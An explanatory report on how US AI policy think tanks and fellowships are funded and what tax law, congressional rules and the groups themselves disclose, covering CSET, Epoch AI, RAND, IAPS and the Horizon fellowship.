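# Funding disclosure at AI policy think tanks and fellowships

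## How the money reaches AI policy groups and what the law makes public

A think tank or fellowship programme discloses its funding by publishing who pays for its work and, in fuller disclosures, how much each funder gave. In the United States, this is mostly voluntary. A charity that works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy must report its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service, but the agency is not allowed to release their names and the charity does not have to publish them. What outsiders can find out therefore depends on how the money reached the recipient and what the donor and recipient chose to put online.

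A policy think tank is a research organisation, usually a nonprofit, whose staff study public questions and try to get their conclusions into law. The United States has more than 1,000 of them. Their researchers advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at them and help draft legislation, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. The Quincy Institute is itself a foreign-policy think tank that campaigns for stricter disclosure. In a policy fellowship, an outside body picks someone with useful expertise and pays their salary while they work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

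Think tanks and fellowships have little to sell. Think tanks give their reports away because they want legislators to read them, and host offices take fellows partly because the fellows cost them little or nothing. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, argues more generally that the benefits of policy advocacy spread so widely that almost nobody can charge for them. It adds that the leading AI companies collect the rewards of faster progress while other people bear much of the risk. As a grantmaker, it has an obvious interest in that argument, though the economics are standard.

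AI policy groups get their money from foundations, individuals, companies and governments. The Quincy Institute counted at least $1.49 billion from the US government, more than $110 million from foreign governments and $34.7 million from large defence contractors going to 50 prominent think tanks over roughly five years from 2019. Nearly all the US government money went to RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for federal agencies. The count leaves out foundations and individual donors, who matter far more in AI policy.

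Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its staff research causes and recommend grants, and most of the money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple chose this arrangement instead of hiring grantmaking staff at Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation had given $7 billion to date and would likely give another $2 billion in 2026 as a whole.

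A fast-growing share of Coefficient Giving's money goes to AI. The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals cover technical safety research, security and field-building, so they don't measure what policy groups alone receive. But some of the grants are large by any think tank's standards. For example, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, received a renewal of $68 million over three years.

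When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Grants listed under the old name almost always came from that couple's money, but those listed under the new name may include money from others.

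### What the tax returns show

US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which get theirs from a wider range of sources. Most think tanks are public charities. Both kinds of charity file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that anyone may read, but the rules on disclosing donors' names differ.

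A public charity files Form 990 with a schedule of donors, Schedule B, that gives each large contributor's name, address and amount contributed. The basic threshold for listing a donor is $5,000 a year, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). A charity that passes a test of broad public support lists only those who gave more than $5,000 or 2 percent of its total contributions, whichever is higher. In the IRS's example, a charity that raises $700,000 has a threshold of $14,000, so it does not list a donor who gave $11,000. A think tank that passes the same test and raises $20 million would not have to list anyone who gave $400,000 or less.

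The public copy of the schedule shows the amounts, but the charity can remove the names. The IRS can't release them either, because § 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code gives it no authority to disclose a contributor's name, except for private foundations and political organisations. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, this protection does not cover donors whom a charity named in its original application for tax exemption. These rules do not stop a charity from publishing its own list of funders.

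A private foundation files Form 990-PF, and both its donor schedule and its list of grants are public. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require the foundation to list every grant it paid during the year, with a purpose more specific than "charitable" or "educational", and every grant it approved for later payment. The best legal record of who funds a think tank is therefore in other organisations' tax returns, and a researcher has to know or guess which ones to search.

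### Five routes from donor to recipient

A direct grant from a private foundation is the easiest to trace. The foundation's tax return lists the recipient, the sum and the purpose, while the recipient's public return lists at most the sum. Each return covers a full year and appears only after that year ends, so the information is delayed.

Some grantmakers, including Coefficient, publish a database of their grants, though no law requires it and the grantmaker decides what to include and when. These databases can reveal what a recipient's own announcement leaves out. In January 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that was about to set up a technical governance team, published *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which named five principal supporters but not how much each gave. An entry from Coefficient's database, as copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), records a three-year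 grant to FAR.AI of $28,675,000, dated September 2025. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant, Coefficient supplied perhaps nine-tenths of the announced total.

A gift through a donor-advised fund is much harder to follow. The fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. Once the donor has paid in, the sponsor has legal control of the money, as the IRS explains, but the donor can still advise where it should go. If someone puts $1 million into such an account and recommends a grant to an AI policy think tank, the sponsor's public return can omit the donor's name because the sponsor is a public charity. The return names the think tank, because the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to list every US organisation to which it granted more than $5,000 in the year. But Schedule I has no column for the person who recommended the grant. The sponsor's reporting on the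 accounts themselves is limited to their number and their total assets, contributions and grants, according to the Council on Foundations' *Tax Reporting for Organizations that Hold Donor-Advised Funds*.

Private foundations can also use donor-advised funds. A foundation that pays into a fund it advises must report the payment and explain its charitable purpose, but its Form 990-PF, which normally shows who received its grants, may name only the fund's sponsor and not the group that eventually gets the money.

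RAND's *How We're Funded* page, updated in October 2026, shows how donor-advised funds can obscure who gave the money. The page lists donors whose support totaled at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year, including four sponsors of donor-advised funds. One entry under unrestricted gifts reads "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". The other entries for these sponsors don't say who recommended the gift. They are Vanguard Charitable, under unrestricted gifts, and National Philanthropic Trust, Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360, under gifts for particular purposes. Each of these names may represent one donor or several, and readers can't tell whether any of them is a major shareholder in an AI company. The entry that mentions Coefficient doesn't identify the donor either. Coefficient now advises many donors, so the money could have come from Moskovitz and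 Tuna or from somebody else.

Fiscal sponsorship hides the recipient more than the donor. A project with no legal entity of its own operates inside an established charity, which receives its grants and files the only tax return. A foundation that supports the project will list the sponsor as the recipient on its Form 990-PF, and the project's name appears only if the foundation writes it in the purpose column. The sponsor's Schedule I also omits the project's money, because the IRS excludes funds for affiliates that are not separate legal entities. The 2 percent threshold applies to the sponsor's total contributions, so at a sponsor that takes in $100 million and qualifies for the 2 percent rule, a donor could give one small project $2 million and stay off the donor schedule, even in the version the IRS sees. A grantmaker's database may then be the only public record that lists the donor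 and the project together.

A company can give from its own account without leaving a public trace. Tax returns are generally confidential, with exceptions for tax-exempt organizations but not for businesses. The recipient names the company on a donor schedule that only the IRS sees. The public learns of the gift when the company or the recipient mentions it, sometimes by accident. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) publishes no donor list, but the Quincy Institute found that a moderator at an AEI event had thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

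Company money can also arrive through an intermediary. One of FAR.AI's five supporters was the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. FAR.AI's announcement does not break down the fund's support by company. Money from a foundation with ties to a company is easier to trace than money from the company itself, because the foundation falls under the rules for charities. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year (Fortune, 2026). Its tax return will have to name the US organisations that get more than $5,000, whether it files as a foundation or as a public charity.

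Gifts from the personal wealth of AI company staff and investors are harder to classify. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for that money. The gifts would legally come from individuals, but a think tank could list them under the donor's name, the sponsor of a donor-advised fund or Coefficient Giving.

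A paid contract does not go on the donor schedule, because the IRS does not count fees for services as contributions. The return need not name the client at all. Federal contracts are public in practice, because the government publishes its awards in a searchable spending database. That database covers most of RAND's work, since federal agencies supplied about $334 million of its $470 million in revenue in the 2025 financial year, by RAND's own figures. RAND also voluntarily names its larger private and foreign clients, separately from its donors.

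Other clients can remain undisclosed. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, received $250,000 for a private report on the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that was an obstacle to the United Arab Emirates' plans to import drones. The Quincy Institute's account of the deal relies on emails between the center's chief executive and the Emirati ambassador, which The Intercept reported. The center's public tax return would not have had to name the payer, whether it recorded the money as a gift or as a fee.

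### What witnesses tell the House of Representatives

Think tank staff who testify before a House committee are subject to a separate "Truth in Testimony" rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes the current version. Witnesses from outside government must disclose the amount and source of any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months, if the money relates to the subject of the hearing. They must also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee posts these disclosures online a day before the testimony if it can, and no later than a day after. The Foreign Affairs Committee also asks about foreign-government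 money still under negotiation.

The form's funding questions cover only money from governments, not foundation grants, individual gifts or company money. An AI policy researcher whose institute relies on Coefficient's grants can therefore complete the form truthfully without mentioning Coefficient. Some witnesses volunteer more. At a hearing on a Pentagon drone programme, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute disclosed funding from three defence companies with a stake in the matter.

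Witnesses also have some discretion over what "relates to" the hearing. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* looked at 21 appearances before the Foreign Affairs Committee between 2016 and 2018 by experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank. Witnesses reported no relevant foreign-government funding for fourteen of the appearances and some for six, and one form was missing. The witnesses who reported none did not necessarily break the rule. They may have read it narrowly, which its wording allows.

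Witnesses can also avoid disclosing their employer's funding on the form by testifying in a "personal capacity", on behalf of no organisation. Sludge (2021) described this as routine when the House added the question about fiduciary roles in January 2021 to close the loophole. The question works for board members, but ordinary researchers are usually not fiduciaries, and the Quincy Institute was still asking Congress to close the loophole years later.

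The form in a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) hearing record warned that knowingly giving false material information, or concealing material information, was a crime. The rule has little force within the House, though, because a breach can hold up a bill on the floor only if a committee member objected in time and the committee mishandled the objection.

The Quincy Institute says that witnesses often fill in the forms inaccurately and sometimes do not file them, but its best-known numbers do not measure compliance with the rule. In 2021 its adviser Eli Clifton reported that fewer than 30 percent of think tank witnesses before the Foreign Affairs Committee fully disclosed their donors, which the rule has never required of them. The institute's figures for 2021 to 2024 describe the witnesses' employers. It found that 34 percent of such witnesses came from think tanks that reveal no donors,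 89 percent from think tanks that take foreign-government money and 79 percent from think tanks that take money from top Pentagon contractors. The institute's data come from think tanks' own donor lists, so a think tank with no list could hardly be counted as taking foreign money, yet 34 and 89 add up to more than 100. Most likely the 89 and 79 percent figures cover only witnesses whose employers publish a list. None of the numbers is specific to hearings on AI.

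Witnesses before Senate committees do not have to fill in any such form.

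## How AI policy think tanks list their funders

No law requires a funder list, so each think tank decides whether to publish one, the smallest gift to include and whether to give amounts. Four groups that work on AI policy each do this differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, sorts its donors into six funding bands. Epoch AI lists the date and exact amount of most gifts it receives. RAND names its larger funders but doesn't say how much each gave, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes its funders in a few sentences.

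### What CSET's bands hide

CSET's *Funding Policy* lists one donor, Open Philanthropy, in the top band of "$10,000,000+". Six donors are in the next band, $1 million to $9,999,999, including Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Apple, Microsoft, Google Research and the data company Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave between $2,500 and $14,999. Together, those five company donors gave between $62,500 and about $815,000, which is less than Google.org alone gave.

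The list has no date or stated time period, but the amounts look like running totals since CSET's founding.

The top band has no upper limit, so donors of $10 million and $100 million are listed the same way. Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total $101.92 million. According to its *Georgetown University*, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch CSET. It added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records another $38.92 million over three years in August 2021.

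CSET announced the last increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the grantmaker's figure. Neither CSET's announcement nor the grantmaker's entry explains the difference. Both figures fit CSET's statement that the increase brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The announcement also called Open Philanthropy CSET's "main funder", which the donor list does not show.

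Based on the bands alone, Open Philanthropy could have supplied anywhere from 13 percent of the money to nearly all of it. This assumes that the list covers every gift since 2019 and that each entry stands for one donor. Under the same assumptions, the other donors gave between about $7.9 million and $66 million in total, and including the three published grants narrows Open Philanthropy's share to between 61 and 93 percent. Counting each band at its lower end, as the Quincy Institute does for the donors it tracks, would put Open Philanthropy's giving at about a tenth of the actual amount.

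Open Philanthropy's write-up of the founding grant also includes information that would not fit on a donor list. CSET's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. It also worried that CSET's work might draw regulators' attention to AI too early. CSET staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

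Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time of the 2021 increase, argued that this kind of funding lets researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. This is an advantage over project grants, since a funder who pays for several years at once has less influence over any single report. But a center that gets most of its money from one source still depends heavily on the next renewal.

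CSET has a written procedure for conflicts of interest, in addition to Georgetown's own policy. Employees must tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and financial interests that may overlap with their work. CSET records these in a register that outsiders can't see, and reviews it biannually and whenever a new project starts. It can then add a disclosure to a report, take someone off a project or use another remedy. The procedure covers employees' interests, and CSET's page on it describes no similar check for reports that affect a donor.

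CSET also lists anonymous donors in its two lowest bands. If each band has one anonymous donor, the two together gave at most about $215,000, a small sum next to $100 million. CSET does not explain on the page who may stay anonymous, and both bands include companies. Other think tanks have clearer rules. According to the Quincy Institute, the Brookings Institution refuses anonymity to companies and governments but may grant it to foundations and individuals. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities grants it to any donor who asks, unless the law requires a name. The Quincy Institute counted at least $14 million in anonymous contributions to 50 leading US think tanks in 2023.

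### Exact sums for gifts, but not for clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, with a date and usually an exact sum, which makes it easy to work out how much the institute depends on its largest funder. Coefficient Giving, including its gifts as Open Philanthropy, supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed, or 96 percent. These totals exclude donations under $70,000, income from clients, and a gift from Schmidt Sciences, the only one listed without a sum.

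Even this list probably understates how much Epoch AI will rely on Coefficient in the future. The latest entry, for October 2026, is $22,732,096, almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient announced. Epoch AI is most likely listing the renewal one year at a time, in which case about $45 million of promised money is not on the page yet.

A recipient can name the person behind a donor-advised fund, as Epoch AI does for the three gifts it marks as coming from such funds. The donors are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype ($600,000), Likith Govindaiah ($400,000) and Carl Shulman ($100,000). RAND's list mostly names only the charities that sponsor these funds.

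Epoch AI is less open about its clients. It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with investment firms and government bodies, and describes the work it did for each, such as developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI and evaluating models for xAI. But it doesn't say how much each client paid, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has paid it more than its second-largest listed donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000. It may also leave out engagements under $30,000. Epoch AI writes that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research.

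This matters because Epoch AI publishes research about the same companies. It says it seeks full editorial independence over work it can publish, and it commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also discloses that it invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, a financial interest that a list of donors would not show.

### Names without sums, and a description without names

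RAND reports dollar amounts only by category of income. It lists $59.2 million from contributions, $32.2 million from foundations and $2.9 million from private-sector clients. The gift that Coefficient Giving recommended could therefore be anything from the list's $100,000 minimum to tens of millions of dollars.

RAND's size makes its list even harder to use for anyone interested in AI, because the organisation also studies health care, schools, policing and much else, and the list does not match funders to subjects. Tallinn appears among the donors who gave for a particular purpose, but RAND doesn't state the purpose. Microsoft's Dutch branch appears among the private-sector clients, also without a project. According to the Quincy Institute, RAND takes no funds from firms whose main business is supplying the US Department of Defense.

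IAPS describes its funders in *Governance* but doesn't name them. It says it accepts no money from for-profit organisations and gets all its funding from nonprofit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. Another version of its funding text names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and also lists an allied government and individuals. The two versions can't both describe the same period, because a government is neither a philanthropic organisation nor an individual donor.

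The version in which IAPS refuses for-profit money is probably the older one. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a launch post that describes work planned for 2024, includes the refusal. A more recent home page, IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, still calls intellectual independence a core value and links to a funding policy, but does not repeat the refusal. This is weak evidence that the policy changed. IAPS may have just shortened its home page, and taking government money does not mean that it takes money from companies.

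The grantmaker's records give the amounts that IAPS leaves out. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a general support grant of $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025. The three grants total about $15.3 million. The latest alone is worth almost $5.8 million a year, and neither version of IAPS's text indicates that scale. IAPS's statement that it accepts no for-profit money could be accurate even if one philanthropic funder pays for most of its work.

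### Applying the Quincy Institute's score

The Quincy Institute rates think tanks from zero to five stars with five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is there a public list of donors on the website or in the annual report?
2. Is the list free of anonymous donors who gave $10,000 or more?
3. Does the think tank update the list every year?
4. Does it give exact amounts? A yes earns two stars and ends the test.
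5. If not, does it sort donors into four or more funding bands?

The scores below are not the Quincy Institute's own. They come from applying its questions to what the four groups publish.

| Question | CSET | Epoch AI | RAND | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No large anonymous donors | No | Yes | Yes, read literally | No list |
| Yearly update | Unclear | Yes | Probably | No list |
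| Exact amounts (two stars) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Four or more bands | Yes | Not asked | No | No |
| **Stars** | **2 or 3** | **5** | **3, or 2 on a strict reading** | **0** |

CSET gets one star for listing its funders and another for grouping them into six bands by amount. It loses a star because the band that starts at $15,000 includes an anonymous donor. The list has no date, and whether CSET gets a third star depends on how often it updates the list.

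Epoch AI gets full marks even though it does not list the amount of its Schmidt Sciences funding. One missing amount should not affect the rating, because the Quincy Institute gave five stars to the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank that lists exact amounts in almost all cases.

RAND's funder list has no entry marked "anonymous", but a strict scorer would take away the star for this because the donors behind its donor-advised funds are unnamed. The list covers a named financial year and has a recent update date, which suggests that RAND updates it yearly.

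IAPS gets no stars because it has no donor list. A generous scorer might give it one star because one version of its text names two funders.

The score's biggest gap is that it doesn't measure what share of a group's money comes from its largest funder. Epoch AI gets five stars even though 96 percent of its listed donations come from one source. The Quincy Institute also praises the transparency of the Berggruen Institute, which has a single donor. That's reasonable for a measure of disclosure, since both groups make their dependence easy to see. But CSET can earn two or three stars, and RAND about as many, even though readers can't work out the largest funder's share. Any of these groups could fix this by publishing that percentage.

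The score also does not account for the minimum gift each group lists, which is $2,500 at CSET, $70,000 at Epoch AI and $100,000 at RAND. CSET would lose a star for an anonymous gift of $50,000, but Epoch AI and RAND would not, because the gift would be too small to appear on their lists. In this respect, a group can score lower because it discloses more.

A think tank can also get full marks for disclosing its donors while omitting how much the companies that hire it pay, as Epoch AI does. The Quincy Institute notes that the score doesn't measure how easy the information is to find. Some think tanks replace their list of funders each year, so readers have to search web archives to find earlier ones.

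An older rating system gives more weight to donation amounts. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* describes a five-star scale on which think tanks get two stars if they list all or many donors but give little or no financial information. RAND would probably get two stars, or slightly more because it publishes totals by category. Transparify had two raters score each think tank separately and an adjudicator settle disagreements, but it last updated its ratings in 2018.

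### Think tanks that publish nothing

Many US think tanks disclose much less than CSET, Epoch AI or RAND. In its January 2025 study of 50 leading US think tanks, the Quincy Institute rated nine as fully transparent, 23 as partially transparent and 18 as disclosing no donors. It gave itself four stars. It found exact sums at only three of the 50, apart from the Berggruen Institute, which has a single donor.

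By March 2026 the tracker covered 75 foreign-policy think tanks, and about 40 percent of them disclosed no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The share was 36 percent before the institute added 25 think tanks, so the increase does not show that any group became more secretive.

*Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports that only 35 percent of the North American think tanks that answered On Think Tanks' survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. The Quincy Institute's figures imply a much higher rate, about 60 percent, for leading US think tanks. The two samples are very different, since the Quincy Institute studied prominent institutions and On Think Tanks counted whichever think tanks replied. The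 author of the On Think Tanks article also co-wrote the Quincy Institute's study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The America First Policy Institute is one of the groups that do not publish their donors. When *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, criticised it for this, the institute replied that it takes no money from "corporations, the government, or any foreign entity". The institute was defending itself more than explaining its secrecy, and its reply resembles IAPS's refusal of for-profit money. In both cases, readers learn which kinds of funder to rule out, but they must trust the claim and guess who the other funders are. IAPS's main known funder publishes its grants, so outsiders can check at least some of IAPS's funding.

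Funders' own grant listings sometimes reveal support for a think tank that publishes no list of funders. The Ford Foundation, for example, lists a $1 million general support grant to the American Enterprise Institute, approved in May 2025.

### Disclosure inside the publication

Someone who reads a think tank's report may never look at the think tank's funding page. A disclosure in the report itself solves this, and it can be limited to funders with a stake in the subject. CSET's conflict-of-interest procedure allows such disclosures, but only as one possible remedy for an employee's conflict. Epoch AI has committed to disclosing sponsorship of industry-funded research.

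The disclosure form for Bryan Clark's congressional testimony on drones named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics as funders of his employer, the Hudson Institute. A congressional aide could see from the form which companies with an interest in drones supported Hudson, without having to pick them out from the many funders on its general donor list.

Journalists can disclose a think tank's funders when the think tank does not. The Quincy Institute points to a New York Times article about Senator Bob Menendez's ties to Qatar. The article quoted Hussein Ibish of the Arab Gulf States Institute and disclosed that his institute had received money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

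## How fellowships are paid for, and what Politico reported in 2023

A think tank report carries its publisher's name, so readers can at least look up who funds it. A fellow in a Senate office writes memos and draft bills that belong to the senator and don't name the fellow's funder, so the public has to find out who pays the fellow from another source.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the fellowship that drew the most attention in 2023. It trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, then pays them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

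### From application to host office

Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its call for the 2027 cohort, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The call gives salaries, dates and past placements but doesn't name a donor, so applicants who want to know who funds the fellowship have to ask Horizon or search other organisations' grant records. The first applicants could identify the funder more easily because Open Philanthropy advertised the 2022 fellowship under its own name and described its own priorities on the application page.

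Training runs part-time and remotely from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. It covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing. A funder's views could most easily influence fellows during selection and training, but Congress's disclosure rules don't apply until a fellow starts working there.

In April and May the fellows look for a host office. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer. The host learns that Horizon will pay the salary, but no congressional rule requires Horizon to disclose its own funders to the host.

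Horizon starts paying fellows when their placement begins. The base salary for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows (who can only go to think tanks), $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Each also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. If a Senate office hosts the fellow, the fellow's supervisor must report the source and amount of this pay on a public form, which names Horizon but not its donors. House offices file no such form, so the public depends on what Horizon, the fellow or the office chooses to publish.

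The host directs the fellow's work from then on, which limits Horizon's control over it. But this also leaves the host to spot conflicts of interest, which is hard without knowing who Horizon's donors are.

### The October article

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

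Other current and former fellows worked for RAND, CSET, the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two Horizon fellows.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since then, and called the number "in flux".

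Bordelon also described ties between Open Philanthropy and two leading AI companies as of 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz was among the investors who put $124 million into the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy who worked on AI governance, held one of the company's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

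Politico also reported on how the programme chose fellows. According to a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". According to the same document, "ideological diversity" was valued and candidates were not expected to share a worldview. By October 2023, the language was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship. Spokespeople for both organisations said that neither screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

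These statements are compatible, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think them unlikely. But a programme that looks for this interest will probably attract more people who take the risks seriously.

### The criticisms and the replies

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, AI companies or effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to guide charity. He called for full disclosure and compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation.

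Levine replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity. Even then, he said, the funder took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Open Philanthropy wrote on the application page that outside advisors would "help us review and evaluate applications", and that renewing a fellowship would need its agreement. The consultants may have done all the work, but applicants would have thought they were dealing with Open Philanthropy.

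That page also weakens Skaggs's charge, because a funder trying to hide its role would hardly have put its name on the programme. The charge fits the later cohorts better. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Bordelon that Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected for a different reason, saying that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. He described Horizon's fellows as staffers the AI industry was inserting into Congress.

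Levine called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

Stretton overstated the industry's role, since Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker, not an AI company. But Moskovitz's pledge did not remove the financial interest, because a rise in Anthropic's value would still give his philanthropy more money to spend. The pledge also did not address policy interests, and Open Philanthropy had openly listed managing the long-term effects of AI as a priority.

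The host offices mostly answered that elected members and senior staff made the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under supervision, and the House Science Committee said much the same. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be helping write AI bills, but he did not identify any provision that a fellow had written.

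Two academics were more worried about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might turn its attention to AI only once.

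Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones, and that Open Philanthropy also funded groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The article's most specific evidence of lobbying for licensing involved RAND, not a Horizon fellow. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients of his email to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not final. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI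 research that month, but said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

### What was already public

Much of this information was already on public websites. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists a 2022 award of $2,869,940 and names 15 fellows with their hosts. Two worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies and ten in think tanks and other organisations outside government. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the same amount. Bordelon's "nearly $3 million" matches it, so the figure was probably online before the article appeared. Horizon's website listed fellows' placements and biographies, including the OpenAI job of Blumenthal's fellow.

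Readers could not see how much Horizon still depended on Open Philanthropy, but later tax data largely show this. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from Horizon's tax returns, reports $11,937,990 in contributions in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects grants from funders' returns, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The two grants add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 total, although Grantable dates the larger one to 2023.

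Horizon spent little in 2022 and started 2023, the year of the Politico article, with $11.7 million. Its revenue in 2023 was about $4.4 million. At least 73 percent of the money it had available that year therefore came from Good Ventures and the Action Fund.

From Horizon's 2022 return, which its treasurer signed a month before the article, a reader could have worked out how dominant the largest donor was, but not who it was. The public data omit the donor's name and gift. But the return includes another schedule, used to check whether a charity has broad public support, in which each large donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the total. For Horizon, 2 percent was $238,760, and the return excluded $11,599,230 in gifts above that limit. If only one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave $11,837,990, which is exactly the amount of the Good Ventures grant.

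### Company money through a science association

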